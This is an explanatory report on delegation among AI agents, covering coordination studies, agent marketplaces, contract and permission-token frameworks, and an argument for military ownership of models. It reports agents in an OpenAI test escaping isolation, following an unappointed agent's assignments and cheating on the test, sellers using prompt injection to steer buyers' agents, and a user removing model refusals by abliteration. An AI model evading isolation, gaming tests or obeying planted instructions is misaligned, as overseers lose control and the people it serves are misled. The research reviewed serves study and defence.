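Agents also accepted work from each other during an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tests in which it meant to keep its agents isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of these agents found a way to share a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, although nobody had put it in charge, and other agents passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR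 picked at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to that agent. An agent may therefore accept work from another agent that has no authority over it, even when it recognises that the work is outside its own task. But the finding does not show that these agents would have accepted every request, because many were already looking for a way to cheat on the same test and the assignments served that shared goal.

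### When a coordinator controls the group

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested an easier arrangement, in which all the agents work for the same user. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinating agent divides up the work, checks the results and combines them.
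- **Decentralised:** the agents debate as equals until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, but they can also talk to each other.

The researchers tested each arrangement with eight or nine models on six sets of tasks, which made 260 combinations. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the arrangements used the same prompts and tools and had a similar computing budget.

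The table shows how often a single agent succeeded on each set, and how much better or worse two kinds of group did relative to that score.

| Type of task | Single agent's success | Independent group | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
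| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised groups did best on web research (+9 per cent) and office work (+6 per cent). Across all tasks and kinds of group, the average change was close to zero.

Financial analysis suited groups because the work divides easily. One agent could read the news, another a company's official filings, and a third could study the company's operations. The steps in each Minecraft task, however, had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup took only one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

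Coordination also added turns. A centralised group took about 28 turns per task on average, compared with 7 for a single agent. The study's best-supported finding is that extra agents help less once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. But the statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, so this threshold is a rough guide. The researchers also used only 20 software tasks and 20 command-line tasks, so small differences on those sets could be due to chance.

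### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used the records of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1, the estimates were 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for centralised groups.

Independent groups failed on 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53 per cent. Centralised groups failed about as often as single agents. The larger figures, including the 17-fold one, measure wasted effort rather than failed tasks, and on their own they did not predict how well a group performed.

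The independent groups did badly partly because nothing checked one agent's answer against another's. In centralised groups, a coordinator could notice that an agent had left out something important. The omission rate was about 8 per cent in centralised groups and 24 per cent in independent ones.

Coordination also created new mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these mistakes was about 2 per cent in centralised groups but 12 per cent in hybrid groups, where agents dealt with both a coordinator and each other.

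These results are only indirect evidence about agents with separate controllers, because the coordinator could assign work to its agents and check it, and none of the agents had another user with a competing request. They are better evidence about how to divide work than about who should control a provider.

Checking probably still helps when the requester doesn't control the provider, because the requester can compare the provider's answer with other evidence before using it. But if the security agent finds three machines still online, it can only ask the network agent to try again.

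In a further test on web research, a weak coordinator with strong sub-agents did better than a strong coordinator with weak ones in all three companies' model families. With Anthropic's models, the weak coordinator and its strong sub-agents even beat a group made up entirely of strong models, by 42 per cent to 32. A requester with a modest model might therefore gain a lot from a capable provider. However, the sub-agents in this test had no reason to mislead the coordinator, and an outside provider might have one.

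### Buyers' agents and sellers' agents

In a market, a buyer cannot order a seller to accept a deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, nearly all at Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. The buyers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for the one they chose. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

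Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers valued a complete match at twice the items' average price, and anything less at nothing. If a meal cost $11 on average, a match was worth $22 to the customer. If the agent bought a matching meal for $10, the customer gained $12. If it paid $10 to a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the customer lost $10.

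With an ordinary search tool, agents using commercial models did better than a simple rule of buying the right dishes at the lowest price. That rule left out features, which the agents could ask about. When the search tool returned the three businesses that best matched each agent's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

When the ordinary search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more reasoning. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not generally lead to better choices.

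All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. They suspect this also helps explain why more choice did harm, since an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

This bias is a problem for any system in which providers bid for work. A provider that knows about it has a reason to answer before working out whether it can do the job. Smith's managers could also award a contract early, but only if a bid was satisfactory.

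One possible remedy is to have ordinary code hold all the offers until a deadline, then show them to the agent together in random order. The agent might still favour whichever offer it read first, but replying quickly would no longer put a seller's offer first.

### Sellers that lie

The researchers also had one restaurant try to manipulate the buyers' agents. In some versions of the experiment, it claimed awards it had not won, invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at other restaurants. In two others, its description contained a prompt injection. The milder injection was an instruction always to choose that restaurant, and the stronger one added a false claim that competing restaurants were closed or under investigation. The researchers report vulnerabilities across the models they tested.

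False claims and planted instructions need different defences. A buyer's agent should never treat a seller's description as an instruction. But it needs to read claims about awards and reviews, since some will be true and useful. To find out whether a claimed award is real, it would have to check with the organisation that gives it.

A provider could also plant instructions in its A2A agent card, as Costello did in a ServiceNow support ticket.

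The market was simpler than most real ones. The businesses had menus, prices and features, but no limit on the number of customers they could serve. No seller had to turn one buyer away to serve another, so the experiment provides little evidence about who should rank competing requests.

### A test that changes only the controller

None of these three studies changed who controlled the provider while keeping the task the same. A test based on the pay-run example could do this. In one version, the network agent would be the security agent's own sub-agent. In the other, it would have the same model, tools and information but answer to a separate network team.

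The researchers would also have to run each version with and without the payroll team's request. Otherwise, if the separately controlled agent took longer to isolate the machines, they could not tell whether separate control or the competing request caused the delay. They could then measure how many machines each version isolated, whether salaries went out on time, and how often the network agent reported something false.

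Kim and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues have both published their code, so a new study could build on it. The simulated market already has separate controllers, and limiting each restaurant to a few tables would force its agent to choose between customers.

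## Two proposals of 2026: contracts between agents, or command of agents one owns

In February 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that agents hire one another under contracts detailed enough for strangers to work together. In August, Major Cody Nichols of the US Air Force argued that the armed forces should run agents on models they hold themselves, and command those agents as they command troops. The proposals differ on how far an organisation should depend on agents it does not control.

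### Delegation as Google DeepMind defines it

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that determine who does a task and transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. Both sides must know the task's purpose and the limits of their roles, and they need some basis for trusting each other. The definition covers delegation from people to agents, between agents, and from agents to people.

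The framework lists eleven properties of a task that should affect how an agent delegates it. Some, such as cost and duration, are obvious. These five matter most for the company with 40 suspect machines:

| Property | Question | The 40 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How bad would failure be? | The intruder could spread, or salaries could go out late |
| Uncertainty | How much is unknown? | Some of the alerts may be false |
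| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the effects? | Reconnecting a machine is easy, but restarting it may erase evidence for good |
| Verifiability | How hard is it to check the result? | A test can show whether a machine still responds, but not whether the intruder has gone |
| Contextuality | How much background does the provider need, and how sensitive is it? | The network agent needs the list of machines and perhaps the payroll timetable |

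Critical, irreversible tasks need tighter permissions and human approval. A short, routine task may not need a contract, because negotiating one would take more effort than the task is worth.

Much of the framework, including the principal-agent problem, comes from research on human organisations. Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise, which raises the question of how many agents one person can oversee. Contingency theory holds that no single structure suits every organisation, so the researchers want oversight to vary with the task.

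Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can stop a junior crew member from speaking up. An agent trained to follow instructions may similarly accept a request it should question. They also use the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. In a long chain of agents, each one might pass on a request that breaks no rule but makes no sense in the circumstances. They want agents to query such requests, but not so often that the people answering the queries start to approve everything.

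### A contract for the 40 machines

The framework's "contract-first decomposition" lets an agent delegate a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. Otherwise, the agent has to keep splitting the task until every part has a suitable check.

The security agent wants to stop the intruder from spreading, which is hard to check directly. It could split the task into three:

1. Isolate 28 machines. The security agent tries to connect to each one and gets no response.
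2. Let the other 12 reach only the payroll server. A test program on each machine tries other addresses and fails.
3. Preserve the evidence. The machines' own clocks show that none of them has restarted since the alert.

All three checks could succeed while the intruder continues from a 41st machine that nobody has noticed. Someone still has to judge whether the parts together contain the intrusion. The framework allows an agent to assign work to people when it needs human judgement.

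Tomašev and colleagues think a central register of agents is unlikely to scale, so they prefer a market for finding providers. As in Smith's protocol, providers bid for each task, but they also show digital certificates of their skills and can negotiate with the requesting agent in plain language before either commits. The two sides then record the agreement in a smart contract, a program that makes payments and imposes penalties automatically.

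The contract should protect both sides. For example, it should compensate the provider if the requester cancels, and let both sides renegotiate after an unexpected event. These terms could be useful even at a company with only one network agent, where the requester has no choice of provider.

But each contract binds only the parties that signed it. The network team could promise the security team that it will isolate any suspect machine within ten minutes, and promise the payroll team that payroll machines will stay online on pay days. If it could not keep both promises, it would have a reason to break the one with the smaller penalty. The size of the penalties would then determine whose work took priority, although neither the security team nor the payroll team had agreed to rank their work that way.

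The two sides also agree beforehand how the requester will monitor the work. The requester might check only the final result or follow each step, and it might ask the provider for updates or look for the effects itself. If the data are confidential, the provider can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data. That could help with a payroll calculation, but because the proof covers only the computation, it does not show that a machine is off the network.

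If the provider misses its targets, overspends, fails a check or stops replying, the requester can give the task to someone else. The framework lets an agent do this automatically when the task is reversible. If the task is critical and irreversible, the agent must stop the work or refer it to a person. A contract can name a backup provider, and a provider that defaults may have to pay any extra cost of its replacement. The researchers also suggest waiting periods, so that barely qualified agents don't keep passing a task back and forth.

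A higher-priority task is another reason to reassign resources. But the framework does not specify who decides which task has priority when the requesters answer to different people.

### Tokens and liability

Tomašev and colleagues propose "Delegation Capability Tokens" for permissions. An agent with access to a resource puts its credentials inside a token and adds limits. In their example, the token gives read-only access to one project folder on Google Drive. Each agent that passes the token on can add limits but not remove any.

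They suggest building these tokens on Macaroons, an existing design. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, describe a prototype that uses Macaroons for AI agents. The issuer of a token has a secret key. It combines the key with the request's ID number to compute a signature, *s*₀. Each new limit produces a new signature from the previous one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "this project only")

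*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "read only")

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The last agent receives the list of limits and *s*₂. To delete "read only" from the list without being detected, it would also need *s*₁, which it never received. The issuer can check the list by repeating the calculation from its secret key.

Adding a limit this way was 30 times faster than the operation it replaces in a standard OAuth exchange, which requires a request to a central server. But Veski and colleagues assume that the agents' code is not malicious, and that one central authority has a record of what every user and agent may do. Their system therefore suits a single company better than a market of strangers.

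These tokens also pass access in only one direction, from the requester to the provider. The security agent could use one to let the network agent read its intrusion logs. It could not use one to get the machines disconnected, because it has no permission to disconnect them that it could lend. The prototype follows the shared-permissions rule that left Dana locked out of her account, so the provider's side would have to issue the token for a request like hers.

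If agent A asks agent B for a result and B gives part of the work to agent C, B is liable to A for the whole result, including C's mistakes. B can then try to recover the loss from C. In practice, the people or companies behind the agents would have to pay.

For long chains, the framework adds "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority.

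A provider would also deposit a bond before starting work. The requester could challenge the result within a fixed period by posting a matching bond. If software could not settle the dispute, a panel of people or agents would decide it. In a sample bid, a job costing about $5 carries a separate bond of $0.50 to protect against bad bids. Even a much larger bond might not cover a company's losses from late salaries. Any claim beyond the bond would depend on what the provider could pay, as it did with the insolvent security firm that supplied Luminar's doormen.

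### Tests of similar ideas

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a conceptual framework and reports no experiments. Its suggested changes to agent protocols are only illustrations. *AESP* (2026) turns some of the framework's requirements into a system for payments between agents, with eight fixed checks and a queue for human review. Other researchers have tested ideas similar to individual parts of the framework.

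Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, gave coding agents ten small tasks, either as an ordinary request or as a written contract. The contract specified the goal, the files the agent could change and the evidence it had to return. All 64 runs succeeded, so the contracts could not have improved the code. But AI reviewers rated the evidence 4.73 out of 5 with a contract and 3.90 without, not knowing which version the agent had received. The contracts increased the time per run by 38 per cent and token use by 13 per cent.

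That extra evidence would be useful to a requester that cannot watch the provider work. Asking for it explicitly matters, because no agent included a section on remaining risks unless its instructions required one. However, the reviewers came from the same family of models as the coding agents, and human reviewers might have valued the extra material less.

A contract does not help a requester that picks the wrong provider. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten providers, three of which greatly exaggerated their quality. A requester that believed these claims always chose an exaggerator and got an average quality of 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random. A requester given the providers' true quality averaged 0.95.

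Believing the providers' claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those where many providers exaggerated by a lot. The experiment supports the demand for certificates of skill, but its best case gave the requester perfect information, and a real certificate can be wrong or out of date.

*AIP* (2026) tested tokens whose permissions agents can narrow as they pass them on. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks and added about 2 milliseconds to a multi-agent task. It has yet to be validated on real work between organisations, the setting the DeepMind framework is mainly for.

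### "Only one can be the commander"

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay in *War on the Rocks*, Nichols (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat agents as subordinates instead of tools. He says a model with tools and memory becomes part of a fighting unit when a human commander gives it a mission and explains the intent. He applies mission command to agents, so he judges a subordinate by whether it can keep carrying out the commander's intent after losing contact.

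An agent on a vendor's servers fails this test if the connection breaks. An enemy could cut or corrupt the link, and a dispute over policy or a contract could end access before any fighting starts. Nichols points to this year's order for US federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. He argues that such an agent answers to both the unit and the vendor, but "only one can be the commander". He also considers it insufficient to put the vendor's model in a secure military data centre, because a unit can lose contact with that too.

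He therefore wants units to hold some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A unit with the weights can run the model without anyone's permission, examine how it works and retrain it for a mission. Copies of a model share weights, so a hidden flaw could make a thousand agents fail at once. If the commander's staff find the flaw in one copy, they can retrain the model and replace all the copies.

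A force with one commander can still work for someone else, as Moseley's aircraft did for Hagenbeck's troops. But the two generals had a common superior who could order the support to continue. An AI vendor's duty to a military unit usually comes from a contract, which may let the vendor leave.

Nichols also assigns responsibility differently from the DeepMind researchers, who divide it among the links of a chain. A commander can retrain, dismiss or punish a person who fails, but can only withdraw an agent, which has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. He concludes that the commander who fielded the agents must answer for everything they do, including tasks that agents gave each other and no human wrote. This makes the responsible person easy to identify, but that person may have had no realistic chance to prevent the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn against blaming people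 for outcomes they could not control.

Nichols's evidence for his approach is a hobby project in his Maryland basement, where he runs dozens of agents on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers. The agents look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers do. He says that nobody audits the system, that he loses only his own money when it fails, and that he does not claim his results would carry over to combat. The essay gives no success rate and does not compare his agents with a vendor's. The project is good evidence that one skilled person can run many agents on cheap equipment, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform in a war.

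He proposes a year-long trial in which about six officers would each command a unit of agents, with ten human staff. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and avoid lethal force. They could also use vendors' models, so the Pentagon would not have to give those up entirely.

### When the provider is cut off or withdrawn

Contracts can reduce some of the risks that worry Nichols. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gateway, run by a third party both sides trust, that checks a mathematical proof before it lets an agent take each action. Even a malicious agent cannot break the contract's limits. Payment can wait until the agent proves it has finished, after which the requester cannot withhold it.

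But a gateway that blocks forbidden actions cannot make a provider's agent act once someone has switched the agent off. If an outside company ran the network and its agent went offline during the intrusion, the security team might receive compensation while the 40 machines stayed connected. Enforcement also cannot fix a badly written contract, so enforcing a promise to disconnect all 40 machines would still stop the pay run.

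A backup provider helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the main one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too many agents may depend on the same few models. If the main provider and its backup both use one vendor's model, a single government order could make both unavailable. A requester should ask which model a backup runs on, although an A2A agent card need not include this information.

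*Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026), a Mitchell Institute paper by another Air Force officer, gives Nichols some support, though it concerns human commanders and does not discuss AI agents as subordinates. Galey argues that armed forces should share information widely but leave most decisions to people close to the action. In the Battle of Britain, radar stations and observers supplied a common picture of incoming raids, and staff at local sector stations decided when to launch fighters and where to send them, without waiting for London.

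By this reasoning, a system in which a distant server approves each step is fragile. The permission tokens in the CAPMAS prototype only partly solve this problem. An agent can narrow a token and pass it on without contacting the central authority, but the service that receives the token still has to check it with that authority before acting.

Galey would keep central approval for a few decisions, such as those that have irreversible strategic consequences or involve extremely scarce assets. The DeepMind framework makes a similar exception for critical, irreversible tasks. Scarcity also limits what local judgement can achieve, because two commanders who both understand the situation perfectly may still need the same aircraft, and someone above them has to choose.

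### What ownership costs

Nichols's agents cost him a small cloud bill and an extra $150 for electricity. The military units he proposes would cost far more, since each would need ten people, including a lawyer and an officer to certify the technology. That might be more people than a small company has on its entire security team.

The owner may also have to accept a weaker model. Nichols says a new Chinese model, Qwen3.8, fits on a Mac mini and beats Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on specific long tasks. Even if so, it may not match the best closed models in general. He accepts that more computing power improves performance, but argues that a smaller model may suit a particular mission better.

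Someone who holds a model's weights is still subject to its developer's influence, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Nichols uses a technique called abliteration to remove refusals that interfere with his work. He admits that it is imprecise and retests each model before using it. He also suggests training military models on the law of war. The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, want agents to question more requests. A model with fewer refusals may be easier to misuse if someone gives it a bad order or plants an instruction in a document it reads.

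Under his plan, officials from the armed services would certify a modified model before a unit received it. If the unit retrained the model, its own technical officers would certify it again. This is quicker than sending the model back, but it lets one unit both make and approve a change, which weakens the separation that makes a second agent or team a useful check.

Certification may also become outdated. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined 240 testing practices described in public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO. These practices generally assume that a system will behave in use as it did when tested. But an agent can store new memories and gain new tools after the test, so its behavior may change even if nobody retrains it.

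They conclude that tests can support narrow claims, such as how an agent behaves within a defined mission, and that evidence should have an expiry date. They inferred this from existing documents, without testing any agents. The same problem would affect the certificates that bidders show in DeepMind's market.

If the network team held its agent's weights, it could change a behaviour that came from the vendor's training. Ownership would not solve the security team's problem, though, because even if that team held its own agent's weights, it would still have to ask the network team to disconnect a machine.

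The DeepMind framework allows for owned agents as well as hired ones. It draws on transaction cost economics, which explains why firms do some work themselves and buy the rest. An agent can do a task itself, give it to a sub-agent, hire an agent it already trusts or hire a stranger, and each choice has different costs and risks. Owning agents makes sense for a military unit that may lose contact in battle, but not for a company that needs one contract translated each month.

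Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describes this choice as a trade-off between expertise and control. He proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation:

- The user chooses what to delegate and can withdraw permission.
- The agent's authority has clear limits.
- The user can find out what the agent did and why.
- The user can interrupt, challenge or reverse its actions.
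- The user keeps the practical skills needed to supervise it.

The paper is conceptual and concerns people and their own agents, so it does not address two organisations with different goals. A good contract could meet the first two conditions, while ownership makes it easier to inspect and stop an agent. Neither guarantees the fifth condition, because a team that always hires a specialist may forget how to judge the specialist's work, and a commander with dozens of agents may stop following what they do.

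Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. The network team could have an engineer isolate a machine by hand every few weeks. This would be slower than using the agent, but someone would still know how to do it if the vendor withdrew the model during an intrusion.
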